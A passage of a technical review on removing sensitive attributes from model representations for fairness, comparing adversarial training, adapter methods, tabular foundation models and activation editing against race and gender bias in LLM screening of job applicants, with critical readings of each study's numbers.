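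These encoders were small recurrent networks trained from scratch, so the numbers don't carry over directly to BERT or a vision transformer, but the practical advice does. The score of the adversary used in training doesn't show that the sensitive information was removed, so a developer has to train a new classifier afterwards to check for it, preferably on new data. Several of the methods below skip this check.

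Later work applied the same adversarial training to pretrained text models. In *fairBERTs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) keep BERT's vector for the text and train a second network, the generator, to produce a correction that they add to it. A discriminator learns to predict gender from the sum, while the generator learns to prevent that prediction and keep the task prediction right. They also train on copies of the texts with the gendered words swapped, which helps both networks locate the relevant information. They report that corrections learned for one model also made similar models fairer, with little effect on accuracy.

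### Three ways to use adapters

Most developers who fine-tune a large backbone now train small adapters instead of all the weights. In *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025) studied how to remove S while fine-tuning with LoRA adapters when the developer has no access to S, as is common in finance and healthcare. In their setup, a developer has images with task labels, and a compliance officer has other, similar images with gender labels. Both use the same frozen backbone. They may send each other adapters, but not their data or the heads that turn vectors into predictions.

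LoRA replaces a frozen weight matrix W with W + BA. B_S A_S is an adapter trained to predict gender, and B_Y A_Y is the task adapter. Kamalaruban and colleagues compared three strategies against ordinary LoRA.

*Unlearning* subtracts the gender adapter. The officer trains it and sends it over, and the developer then trains the task adapter on top of the altered backbone:

W − λ B_S A_S + B_Y A_Y.

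The idea is that if adding the adapter makes the network better at recognising gender, subtracting it should make the network worse. But the backbone may already represent gender without the adapter, and subtracting the adapter may only flip the sign of some signals, which a head can easily undo.

*Adversarial training* uses gradient reversal. The officer trains an adapter so that a classification head fails to predict gender, and the developer trains the task adapter with the officer's adapter in place. They alternate until training converges, and the final model contains both adapters.

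The *orthogonality loss* uses the gender adapter only as a reference. The officer trains it to recognise gender, then freezes it. The developer trains the task adapter with a penalty meant to keep its matrices perpendicular to the gender adapter's. If B_Yᵀ B_S = 0, the task adapter writes to directions in the layer's output that the gender adapter does not use. The penalty limits only what the task adapter adds, so the frozen matrix W still passes on whatever gender information it did before.

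The paper's formula for this penalty is odd. It sums terms of the form

‖B_Yᵀ B_S − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. This is smallest when the product is I, whereas perpendicular matrices have a product of zero. If the columns of each matrix have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the printed penalty would pull the two adapters together. It is probably a misprint, because the paper uses the same form, correctly, to keep each adapter's own columns perpendicular. Anyone who wants to reproduce the result should check the code.

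The backbone was a vision transformer with 86 million weights, pretrained on 14 million ImageNet pictures. The tasks were to classify people in UTKFace as over 40 or younger, and to recognise baldness, smiling and hats in CelebA. The table gives the true positive rate gap between men and women in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary LoRA | Unlearning | Adversarial | Orthogonality |
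|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 7.0 (89.7%) | 8.6 (89.1%) | 5.7 (87.2%) | 7.6 (89.9%) |
| Bald | 43.3 (98.3%) | 42.9 (98.3%) | 2.5 (95.0%) | 1.7 (98.6%) |
| Smiling | 4.2 (93.0%) | 4.8 (92.9%) | 3.2 (90.1%) | 4.2 (93.2%) |
| Hat | 2.8 (98.5%) | 0.9 (98.5%) | 1.3 (97.2%) | 1.2 (98.6%) |

Kamalaruban and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality loss reduces bias most consistently, that adversarial training helps in some cases, and that unlearning has no clear benefit. The orthogonality loss was the only strategy that never reduced accuracy, but the evidence that it improves fairness comes mostly from the baldness task, and it made little difference for age and smiling. Adversarial training narrowed the true positive rate gap on all four tasks and cut the demographic parity gap for smiling from 14.6 to 11.6 points, but it lowered accuracy by one to three points. For baldness, it also cut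 the share of "bald" predictions that were correct from 57.5% to 30.4%.

The baldness result is also fragile. The test set has about 30,000 photographs, of which roughly 17,000 show women. The published rates imply that the ordinary model classified only about six of those women as bald, so the women's true positive rate depends on a few photographs. For ordinary LoRA, the gap varied by 18 points between training runs.

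Kamalaruban and colleagues measured accuracy and fairness but did not probe the vectors for gender, so their experiment cannot show whether any of the three strategies removed gender information.

### Noise on a separate branch

Tang and colleagues probed the vectors produced by their method, FairNVT, which attaches two sets of adapters to a frozen vision transformer. One set produces a task vector e_Y, and the other produces a vector e_S from which a head predicts gender or age. The method then degrades e_S by shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit C and adding random noise to every coordinate, with a standard deviation proportional to C. The task head receives e_Y and the noisy e_S side by side.

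The training loss has four parts. Two reward correct predictions of Y and S. The third penalises similarity between the two vectors and dependence between e_Y and S, as measured by HSIC. The fourth is the demographic parity gap in the task head's predicted probabilities. The gradient of the task loss does not reach the S branch, so that branch keeps specialising in S.

It may seem strange to build a branch for S and then drown it in noise when the developer could simply drop it. Tang and colleagues' reasoning is that a branch dedicated to S draws that information away from the task vector, where it would be harder to isolate. In the smiling task, with gender as S, new classifiers trained on the frozen vectors gave these results:

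| What the new classifier receives | Balanced accuracy in predicting gender |
|---|---|
| S vector without noise | 99.0% |
| S vector with noise | 50.2% |
| Task vector | 68.6% |
| Task vector and noisy S vector together | 51.7% |
| The same, with the noise averaged over 5 draws | 62.0% |
| The same, with the noise averaged over 50 draws | 92.3% |

The combined vector in the fourth row still contains the sensitive information, even though the probe's accuracy was only 51.7% and classifiers with up to ten hidden layers did no better. The vector includes the full task vector, so a classifier that ignored the noisy half would be right 68.6% of the time. The best possible probe must do at least as well, so the low accuracy means that the noise made the classifiers hard to train. A head on the combined vector could in principle produce a demographic parity gap of at least 2 × 0.686 − 1 = 0.37.

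The last row is relevant when someone can run the model on the same photograph several times. Each run adds different noise to the same S vector, so averaging 50 runs shrinks the noise by a factor of about seven and makes gender predictable again. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that the task vector alone may not be a safe debiased representation for other tasks.

FairNVT's decisions were nevertheless fairer than those of the same backbone with an ordinary adapter. For smiling, the demographic parity gap fell from 16.4 to 9.1 points and the true positive rate gap from 6.9 to 0.7. For wavy hair, they fell from 37.8 to 30.4 and from 37.0 to 23.6. Accuracy also rose, from 89.6% to 93.1% for smiling. However, the baseline seems weak, since ordinary LoRA reached 93.0% on that task in Kamalaruban and colleagues' study.

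Much of the gain in fairness came from the parity penalty. A version with one adapter and only that penalty had gaps of 11.1 and 1.1 points when predicting smiling, with 91.4% accuracy. When predicting big noses with age as the sensitive attribute, it was fairer than the full method on both measures but 2.7 points less accurate.

### A penalty for dependence within each class

Penalties on dependence avoid the contest with an adversary altogether. Shi, Kong and Jiang (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, add a small network after a pretrained backbone, which turns each vector into a new one, Z′, and train it together with the task head to minimise

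L_Y + λ DC(S, Z′) − μ DC(Y, Z′).

DC is the squared *distance covariance*, which is zero only if its two arguments are independent. The middle term reduces the information about S in Z′, and the last term preserves information about Y.

Distance covariance compares how far apart people are in one variable with how far apart they are in the other. With two equally large groups coded as 0 and 1, it simplifies to (B − W)/4, where B is the average distance between people in different groups and W is the average distance between people in the same group. It detects the group difference in the four-point example where LEACE fails, with group 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and group 1 at the other two corners. People in different groups are always 2 apart, while people in the same group are either at the same point or 2.83 apart, which averages 1.41. The penalty is therefore (2 − 1.41)/4, or about 0.15,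 so training pushes the groups together even though their average vectors are equal.

Shi and colleagues offer two versions. One aims to make Z′ independent of S overall, which would guarantee demographic parity. The other aims at equalized odds by computing the penalty separately among people with the same label Y and combining the results. They used the second version in their experiments.

| Data and attribute | True positive rate gap, ordinary training | Gap with the penalty | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy with the penalty |
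|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 15.6 | 9.0 | 79.8% | 77.9% |
| Tweets, dialect | 39.0 | 10.5 | 71.2% | 74.6% |
| UCI Adult, gender | 3.6 | 3.4 | 77.7% | 79.2% |
| Bank marketing, age | 2.4 | 2.3 | 90.7% | 90.6% |

The method worked well on text but made almost no difference on tabular data, where ordinary training already left small gaps. When the task was to recognise wavy hair in CelebA images, it reduced the gap between men and women from 29.1 to 3.5 points, and accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.1%. When the researchers applied it to gender, black hair and pale skin at once, the gender gap was 12.1 points, so protecting more attributes weakened the protection of each.

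The formula that combines the classes weights each one by the number of different sets of four people it contains, which is a drawback for tasks like occupation prediction. Bias in Bios has about 84 times as many professors as rappers, so professors count roughly 84⁴, or 50 million, times as much. The penalty therefore does almost nothing for rare occupations, and a gap among rappers could survive no matter how large λ is.

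To check whether the gains came from Z′ or from the head, Shi and colleagues discarded the head and trained a new one without any fairness term. The gaps hardly changed, at 9.5 points on the biographies and 10.9 on the tweets, which is good evidence that the representation had changed. But the new head predicted the same label, so the experiment does not test reuse for another task. A small gap on one task also does not measure how well a probe could recover S.

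### Learning fair outcomes from artificial tables

Users of TabPFN don't train anything, so none of these methods applies directly. The remaining option is for the supplier to build fairness into pretraining. Artificial tables make this possible because the program that generates them specifies which variables cause which.

Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, use a causal idea of fairness. A decision is fair in their sense if it would have been the same had the person belonged to the other group, with everything that group membership influences changed accordingly. For each pretraining table, their program

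- draws a random network of causes and effects in which S is a yes-or-no variable that nothing else influences,
- generates people's features and outcomes from it,
- cuts every link that leads out of S and generates the outcomes again with the same random noise.

The transformer receives the original table as examples and has to predict the *second* set of outcomes for new rows. Training on about 1.5 million random mechanisms in this way teaches it to estimate what would have happened without the influence of S. The user does not need to supply a causal diagram, which earlier causal methods required and which is seldom known.

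Suppose a test is designed so that a person's score X equals their ability, plus 2 points for men, and an employer has always hired people who score at least 6. A man who scores 7 was hired, but his ability is 5, so he would not have been hired without the unfair bonus. A woman who scores 7 would have been hired either way. The right prediction therefore differs for these two people, and only the sensitive attribute S, here sex, distinguishes them. Hiding S from the representation would make this correction impossible. FairPFN has to use S to remove its effect from the prediction, so it is a different kind of method from gradient reversal.

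Robertson and colleagues tested it on 600 artificial datasets where they knew the true effects. On 40% of them, no competing method was both fairer and more accurate, even though some had access to the true causal model. On data about law school admissions and on UCI Adult, switching S changed the predictions by less than 0.01 on average. For individuals, the change reached almost 0.05 on the law data and 0.2 on UCI Adult. The results on these two datasets depend on the causal diagrams that the researchers assumed to compute them.

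The model protects only one binary attribute, which the user has to name. On the law data, reducing the influence of race made the predictions correlate more strongly with sex. If another variable in the data influences the protected attribute, the model behaves like an ordinary classifier. Its errors were largest on tables with fewer than 250 rows, which give it few examples for inferring the mechanism.

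### Random columns as sensitive attributes

Kenfack and colleagues' model, FairTFM, applies gradient reversal to pretraining and aims at equal decision rates and error rates instead of causal fairness. The difficulty is that a pretrained model must handle whatever attribute its user later designates, and artificial tables have no gender column. Their solution is to let any column play the part of S. Each pretraining step runs as follows:

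1. Generate an artificial table with labels Y.
2. Remove a random column and call it S. If it holds continuous numbers, cut it into groups of random sizes.
3. Split the rows into examples and queries. Hide Y in the queries and replace their S with a fixed placeholder that the model learns.
4. Pass everything through the transformer, which has a separate encoder for S.
5. Predict Y for the queries with one head and S with another, which sits behind a gradient reversal layer.
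6. Update the weights to reduce L_Y + λL_S, with the sign of the S gradient flipped where it enters the transformer.

Kenfack and colleagues argue that hiding random columns still leaves the model with useful features, because a column that serves as S in one table is an ordinary feature in the next. To hide a column in one table and use it in another, the model has to infer from the examples which attribute to hide. A single S head also works for all tables, whereas a conventional adversary would need retraining for each.

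They pretrained on 300,000 small tables and tested on 132 tasks. Of these, 120 came from census data, covering five prediction problems, three sensitive attributes and eight US states. The other 12 came from six older datasets, including COMPAS and German Credit. The table gives averages over the census tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | True positive rate gap |
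|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 77.0% | 0.801 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.098 |
| Boosted trees | 74.4% | 0.760 | 0.116 | 0.144 | 0.097 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 0.695 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.754 | 0.077 | 0.098 | 0.065 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 0.731 | 0.059 | 0.072 | 0.025 |

The paper's summary reports fairness gains of 32% to 75% with a 2% to 11% loss of accuracy, relative to the strongest tabular foundation model. The fairness range is correct for TabPFN-2.5, but the accuracy loss against that model is 5% to 11%; the 2% figure is the loss against boosted trees. Part of the loss comes from the small backbone, nanoTabPFN, rather than the fairness objective. On ten of the tasks, nanoTabPFN and FairTFM with λ = 0.7 were about equally accurate, and FairTFM had smaller fairness gaps.

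The gains were larger on the 12 other tasks. With λ = 25, the demographic parity gap was 0.011, compared with 0.097 for TabPFN-2.5, but accuracy was 70.8% instead of 79.3%. Some of the reduction in the gap may come from the model giving most people the same decision, which would keep the gap small whatever its vectors contain.

FairTFM was also competitive with boosted trees that the researchers retrained for every task under an explicit fairness constraint. On the 12 tasks, the best constrained trees had a demographic parity gap of 0.062 and 77.7% accuracy, while FairTFM with λ = 0.7 had a gap of 0.049 and 75.2% accuracy. Kenfack and colleagues emphasise FairTFM's much higher AUC, 0.803 against about 0.70, but the constraint method combines randomised decisions, so its scores are not designed to rank people well. On the census income task with age as S, the constrained models had better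 trade-offs for error rates. FairTFM's clearest advantage is convenience, because the comparison with trees took over a thousand training runs and FairTFM needed none.

### Whether FairTFM removes S

Kenfack and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished vectors, following one part of Elazar and Goldberg's advice. On the Alabama census income task, the average AUC for predicting gender, race and age was 0.542 with λ = 25, compared with 0.746 for nanoTabPFN without the fairness objective. By the bound that links AUC to decisions, the gap in selection rates that the vectors are known to allow falls from 29 percentage points to 4.

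That is a large reduction, but 4 points is only a lower limit, and it rests on one kind of probe and small test sets. As evidence that useful information survives, the paper reports an AUC of 0.805 for income, compared with 0.834 from the raw columns. That result comes from the model with λ = 0.7, which is not the model that hides S best.

The paper's training objective also does not match its definition of fairness. It defines a representation Z as fair if Z is independent of S given Y, the condition behind equalized odds. But the S head receives only Z, and its loss does not depend on Y, so gradient reversal pushes Z towards full independence from S, the condition behind demographic parity. The two conditions conflict when the groups have different shares of positive labels, and a model that fully satisfied both would be useless. FairTFM stops well short of that, and its equalized odds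 gaps did fall, but a developer who cares about error rates would do better with a separate adversary for each label, as Zhao and colleagues proposed, or a penalty within each class, as in Deep Fair Learning.

### Who has to know S

Removing S from a representation requires someone to know it, and the methods differ in who that is.

| Method | Who needs S for training | Whether a new person's S is needed |
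|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal, FairNVT, Deep Fair Learning | The developer | No |
| Adapters in Kamalaruban and colleagues' study | A compliance officer | No |
| FairPFN | Nobody, but the user supplies S in the example rows | Yes |
| FairTFM | Nobody, but the user supplies S in the example rows | Not according to the paper |

A bank that is not allowed to collect gender cannot use the approach in the first row. It also cannot use FairPFN, which needs the gender of every new applicant as well as that of the past clients in the example rows. It can use FairTFM only if it can get the gender of its past clients. The arrangement with a compliance officer was designed for this case, but its privacy protection is limited. The officer never sends anyone's gender, but the unlearning and orthogonality strategies both require sending an adapter trained to recognise it. A developer could turn that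 adapter into a working gender classifier by adding a head and labelling a few hundred photographs by eye. An adapter can also carry traces of the individual records it was trained on. *Differential privacy*, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result, would limit these traces. Kamalaruban and colleagues leave it to future work and expect that it could make the fairness methods less effective.

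The last cell of the table is uncertain because the FairTFM documents are inconsistent. The paper replaces a new client's S with the placeholder, so the bank doesn't have to ask for it. But the *Model Card* for the released models lists their intended use as cases where S is known both for the examples and at prediction time, and its sample code passes in S for the new rows. A bank that does not know its applicants' gender should therefore first check that the software ignores that input. The card also restricts the released models to binary attributes and binary outcomes.

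## Whether removing the information makes decisions fairer

The case for removal depends on less leakage leading to smaller gaps in decisions. Complete removal guarantees a demographic parity gap of zero, but every practical method leaves some information about S in the representation, and many developers care more about true positive rates than about selection rates. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether partial removal helps.

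### Eight training methods on two datasets

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) tested whether removing the information makes decisions fairer in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* They trained text classifiers with eight methods and, for each, measured how well a nonlinear probe could predict the sensitive attribute S from the last hidden layer and how much true positive rates differed between groups.

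One task is to classify tweets as happy or sad, with dialect as S. The 100,000 training tweets are deliberately skewed so that 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones are in African-American English. The test tweets contain equal numbers of each combination of mood and dialect, so a classifier that has learned to infer mood from dialect makes many mistakes on them. The other task is to predict occupation from the Bias in Bios biographies, with gender as S. The researchers froze the pretrained backbones, DeepMoji for tweets and BERT for biographies, and trained a small network on top.

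Some of the methods aim to hide S, including INLP, training against three adversaries, and two contrastive methods that Shen and colleagues propose. Contrastive training moves the vectors of texts with the same label closer together and those of other texts further apart. Shen and colleagues add a term for S with the opposite sign, which mixes the groups together, either across the whole dataset or within each label. Other methods resample or reweight the training examples to even out errors, without trying to remove S from the vectors. Another gives the network S as an extra input.

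The table shows the root mean square of the true positive rate gaps, in percentage points, and the probe's accuracy.

| Method | Tweets, gap | Tweets, probe | Biographies, gap | Biographies, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.8 | 87.9% | 14.9 | 98.0% |
| INLP | 14.4 | 86.7% | 11.4 | 97.6% |
| Three adversaries | 9.6 | 78.8% | 9.4 | 88.6% |
| Mixing groups overall | 11.9 | 54.2% | 15.7 | 76.3% |
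| Mixing groups within each label | 15.9 | 80.1% | 14.8 | 84.9% |
| Resampling | 9.4 | 88.4% | 10.5 | 98.0% |
| Reweighting | 9.9 | 85.7% | 11.6 | 97.2% |
| S as an extra input | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 | 100% |

Gaps can shrink even when the information remains. Resampling left the probe as accurate as before and gave the smallest gap on the tweets, and the network that received S as an input did about as well. No method reduced accuracy by more than a point.

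The table is less clear about whether removal is sufficient. Mixing the groups overall brought the probe's accuracy close to chance on the tweets and cut the gap by more than two thirds. On the biographies, the same method lowered the probe's accuracy by 22 points, to 76%, and the gap did not shrink. Much of the information was still there, though, so the method failed after only partial removal.

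Shen and colleagues also computed the correlation between the two kinds of fairness, which was 0.072 for the tweets and −0.222 for the biographies. They conclude that there is no meaningful relationship. These numbers are weaker evidence than the table. The researchers sorted the eight methods into five families, fitted a normal distribution to the results of each, and computed the correlations from 20,000 artificial points drawn per family. The 100,000 points contain no more information than the original five runs of each method. The low correlation is also partly due to the choice of methods, several of which reduce gaps without trying to hide S. The researchers also chose each method's settings by accuracy and gap size, ignoring leakage.

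Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) reach a similar conclusion about stereotypes in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*. They found no correlation between how strongly a model associates groups with loaded words and how fairly it performs. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022) gives reason for caution about any ranking of methods. It compared debiasing methods on sentiment, occupation and regression tasks, and found that their relative performance depends strongly on conditions such as class imbalance. It warns against drawing general conclusions from the standard datasets, which Shen and colleagues used.

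### How leakage can fall while the gap stays

In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the model selects 230 of the 500 people in group A and 110 of the 500 in group B. It selects 80% of the qualified people in A and 60% of those in B. Suppose Z consists of a group marker and a digit that is 1 for exactly the people the model selects, and the head uses only the digit.

A probe that uses the marker identifies everyone's group correctly. If the developer deletes the marker, the best remaining probe guesses A for every 1 and B for every 0, which is correct for 230 + 390 = 620 people. This reduces leakage from 100% to 62%, and the largest demographic parity gap that any head could produce from 1 to 0.24. The actual head still selects the same people, so its demographic parity gap remains 0.24 and its true positive rate gap remains 0.20. To narrow either gap, the developer would have to change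 the digit, which is also the part of Z that contains information about qualifications.

Something similar may have happened with the biographies, though Shen and colleagues suspect that contrastive training works poorly with 28 occupations. When they kept only two, overall mixing was competitive with the other methods.

Removing the sensitive attribute completely can leave a true positive rate gap too. For example, a classifier might always be right about the sentiment of tweets in one dialect and guess at random in the other, where half of the tweets in each dialect are happy and Z is the prediction. The classifier labels half of each dialect "happy", so no probe can recover the dialect from Z and the demographic parity gap is zero. But it finds every happy tweet in one dialect and only half of them in the other.

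Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that, on balanced data like theirs, a representation with no leakage also satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds. The example shows that this is not true in general. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) also distinguish overall independence from independence within each label when they ask whether medical imaging models should have to hide patients' demographics.

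### Erasing dialect in small steps

Because Obliviator erases an attribute in rounds, researchers can use it to see what happens as one method removes more and more of S, which they cannot see by comparing different methods. Akbari and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on DeepMoji vectors at several stages of erasure, once with a balanced mix of dialects and once with the same 80% skew that Shen and colleagues used. Gaps are in percentage points.

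| Probe accuracy on dialect | Balanced: accuracy | Balanced: parity gap | Balanced: true positive rate gap | Skewed: accuracy | Skewed: parity gap | Skewed: true positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 10.8 | 13.6 | 72.4% | 37.5 | 38.2 |
| 75% | 75.3% | 6.7 | 10.3 | 70.4% | 22.9 | 23.5 |
| 65% | 74.8% | 2.8 | 9.2 | 64.1% | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| 55% | 74.5% | 2.4 | 9.1 | 57.8% | 6.7 | 9.2 |

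Here, less leakage went with smaller gaps, as the removal view predicts. The demographic parity gap fell most of the way to zero, but the true positive rate gap stopped shrinking at about 9 points in both versions, even with further erasure.

Some arithmetic suggests why. If half of the test tweets in each dialect are happy, as in the benchmark that this experiment follows, the share of tweets labeled "happy" is the average of the classifier's true and false positive rates. When that share is nearly equal in both dialects, a true positive rate 9 points higher in one dialect requires a false positive rate about 9 points lower. The classifier is then more accurate on that dialect, for happy and sad tweets alike. It is a milder version of the imaginary classifier above, and hiding the dialect does not correct the difference in accuracy.

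The skewed columns can also be compared with Shen and colleagues' results, because the two ordinary classifiers have almost the same accuracy and gap. Resampling reduced the true positive rate gap to 9.4 points with 75.1% accuracy. Obliviator reduced it to 9.2 points, but accuracy was 64.1% at that stage and fell to 57.8% with more erasure. On this one measure, erasure did about as well as resampling, but its accuracy was at least 11 points lower. Part of that loss comes from running Obliviator without sentiment labels. Shen and colleagues' overall mixing, which uses the labels, hid dialect about as well with 75.8% accuracy, although they tested it with only one type of probe.

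Akbari and colleagues found that the gaps also shrank on other data. When the task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, the demographic parity gap fell from 21.9 points to 0.6 and the true positive rate gap from 21.1 to 4.2. On the biographies, the true positive rate gap fell from 15.7 to 4.6 points with BERT and from 15.2 to 6.6 with DeepSeek.

The biography result needs some care. With BERT, the average difference between the shares of men and women assigned to an occupation fell only from 2.04 to 1.47 points. Summing over the 28 occupations as before, the shares of men and women still differ by about 21 points for some set of predicted occupations, so the best probe on these vectors would predict gender with a balanced accuracy of at least about 60%. The table of gaps also omits occupation accuracy, and a classifier can have a smaller true positive rate gap simply because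 it correctly identifies the occupations of fewer people of either gender.

### Replacing the last layer

If leakage limits what a future head could do, it should predict a new head's gaps better than the current head's. An experiment in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) bears on this. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the biographies after altering the training data in one of three ways. They discarded biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, duplicated biographies to reach the same balance, or removed names and gendered words. Then they froze the network and trained a new last layer on the *original* biographies.

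Leakage was measured as compression, based on the minimum description length of people's genders. Higher compression means a probe can extract gender more easily. The table measures bias as the correlation between occupations' true positive rate gaps and their shares of women.

| Training data | Compression | Correlation, fine-tuned classifier | Correlation, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
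| Duplicated to balance | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Discarded to balance | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Discarding biographies reduced the finished classifier's bias the most but hardly changed how much gender information the vectors held. After the new layer was trained on the original data, most of the bias returned. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. Compression, their measure of gender information in the vectors, explained about 5% of the variation in the total true positive rate gap before the layer was replaced and 45% afterwards. In a task that involved identifying whom a pronoun refers to, compression explained 82% of the variation in their main bias measure before the replacement and 71% afterwards.

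This supports the removal view when someone reuses the backbone, and the opposing view otherwise. The percentages rest on a handful of training conditions, each repeated with ten random seeds, so they mostly reflect differences between those conditions. The last row also counts against removal, because scrubbing more than halved the compression but the new classifier's gaps still followed the gender make-up of occupations almost as closely as with the original data. Orgad and colleagues had success with discarding biographies, but Steed and colleagues found that the same remedy hardly changed RoBERTa's bias. The results may differ partly because the studies measured bias differently.

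### Language models that screen job applicants

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested removing sensitive attributes from large language models in a hiring task. They added names and pronouns that suggest a Black or White man or woman to 111 real CVs from people in information technology, then asked the model whether each candidate should get an interview. The rest of the CV stayed the same, so any difference in interview rates came from the name or pronouns.

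Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, one of which warned of legal consequences for discriminating either for or against disadvantaged groups. With short, generic prompts, the average gaps were about 2 points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. With Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates over White ones by 6 to 9 points, and Mistral Small did so by nearly 12. With some instructions, the gap reached 15 points.

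When gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White candidates and female over male candidates. This held for all the models and the pages of Meta, General Motors and Palantir. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's page made little difference. Every run included the anti-discrimination instructions, so the experiment cannot show whether they contributed to the direction of the bias.

Asking the model for a sentence or two of reasoning before its answer helped at first, but the race gap grew when the prompt also told the model to accept only about the top 10% of applicants. The average gap rose from 0.1 to 7.4 points for Gemini, from 2.4 to 7.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 3.9 to 4.6 for GPT-4o. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name.

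The models also responded to college affiliations. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymised CVs saying that the candidate belonged to an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory. Four open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by about 2 to 8 points on average. College names may also suggest prestige or region, so race is not the only possible explanation.

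### Moving everyone to the midpoint

Their remedy, *affine concept editing*, changes the activations inside the model and leaves its weights and the prompt alone. It works as follows for race, and in the same way for gender:

1. Run the model on short artificial scenarios, about hiring, credit and similar decisions, that describe people from each group. In each layer, average the activation vectors over all tokens. This gives two means, r₊ and r₋.
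2. Subtract one mean from the other and divide each entry by its standard deviation, so that entries with naturally large fluctuations don't dominate. Scale the result to length 1 and call it u. Karvonen and Marks call the division whitening.
3. Compute the midpoint between the groups along this direction, b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. When the model processes a CV, shift the activation v of every token in every layer to that midpoint:

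v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

The full edit subtracts one such term for race and one for gender. If texts about women average 52 along the gender direction and texts about men average 48, the edit sets every text to 50, a small change for either group. A simpler edit sets the value to 0, which moves every activation far from its usual range. In early trials, this left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Setting every text to one value also differs from subtracting a trained gender adapter, which gave no clear benefit in Kamalaruban and colleagues' tests on images.

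The table shows averages over the four instructions, with Meta's page in the prompt. The race gap is the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Model | Race gap, before and after | Overall interview rate, before and after | MMLU score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6, −0.6 | 39.7%, 32.9% | 79.9%, 79.8% |
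| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1, −0.5 | 79.6%, 79.3% | 75.7%, 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8, 0.5 | 83.1%, 86.7% | 77.3%, 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3, 0.2 | 53.5%, 67.0% | 73.2%, 69.5% |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. These are averages over the four instructions, so a gap favouring White candidates under one instruction can cancel a gap favouring Black candidates under another. The largest remaining gap under a single instruction was 5.4 points, in favour of women. One point is about two decisions out of 222, so some of the remaining bias is noise, and the reduction is still large.

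The edit also reduced the average gaps on the college test to about 2 points or less, even though its directions came from scenarios unrelated to colleges. For Gemma 3 12B, the gap went from 7.6 points in favour of the historically Black colleges to 2.1 points against them.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in overall interview rates mainly to the correction of the bias. That fits Mistral, where the rate for Black candidates fell to roughly the level of White candidates, but not Gemma 3 12B, where the rate rose from 58.6% to 67.1% for Black candidates and from 48.3% to 66.9% for White ones. Both groups ended up with higher rates than either had started with, so the edit also made the model more lenient in general.

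### Use without complete removal

Karvonen and Marks changed the activations along particular directions and the decisions changed, so their experiment, unlike a probe, can show that a model's decisions depend on race. The college result suggests that the models represent a Black-sounding name and a historically Black college in partly the same way, and that the shared part of the representation affects who gets an interview.

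The edit probably leaves race detectable. Linear guardedness requires the groups to have equal averages, and this edit equalises them only along u. For example, if the averages are (3, 8) and (0, 0) and the two coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 2, dividing the difference by the standard deviations gives (3, 4), so u = (0.6, 0.8) and the midpoint is 4.1. The edit moves the averages to (0.54, 4.72) and (2.46, 3.28). Both have the value 4.1 along u, but a linear classifier could use the remaining difference between them. Nonlinear traces would also remain. Karvonen and Marks say that they wanted to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions without necessarily erasing how the model represents them. On that reading, their result supports intervening on Z but gives little support to the stricter demand that S be unrecoverable from it.

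Some evidence suggests that such edits can fail to generalise. Karvonen and Marks discuss a 2025 experiment in which Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan erased a set of race-related directions from two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Bias fell by about half, but the edit carried over poorly to prompts with a different template. Karvonen and Marks' own edit passed a harder test, because they derived it from artificial scenarios and it still worked on real CVs with company text. However, they tested only one occupational field, two racial groups and two genders, and their prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. The edit also requires access to a model's activations, so an employer who uses GPT-4o or Claude through an online service cannot apply it.

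The largest omission is a record of which applicants were qualified. Without it, nobody can compute a true positive rate gap or check equalized odds. Comparing identical CVs with different names shows whether the name changes the decision, but real applicants from different groups also send different CVs. A model could ignore the name and still reject more qualified women than men, for example if it undervalued career paths more common among women. MMLU does not measure how well a model chooses candidates either. After the edit, Gemma 3 12B invited 67% of the applicants instead of 54%, and whether the additional candidates deserved an interview cannot be determined from these data.
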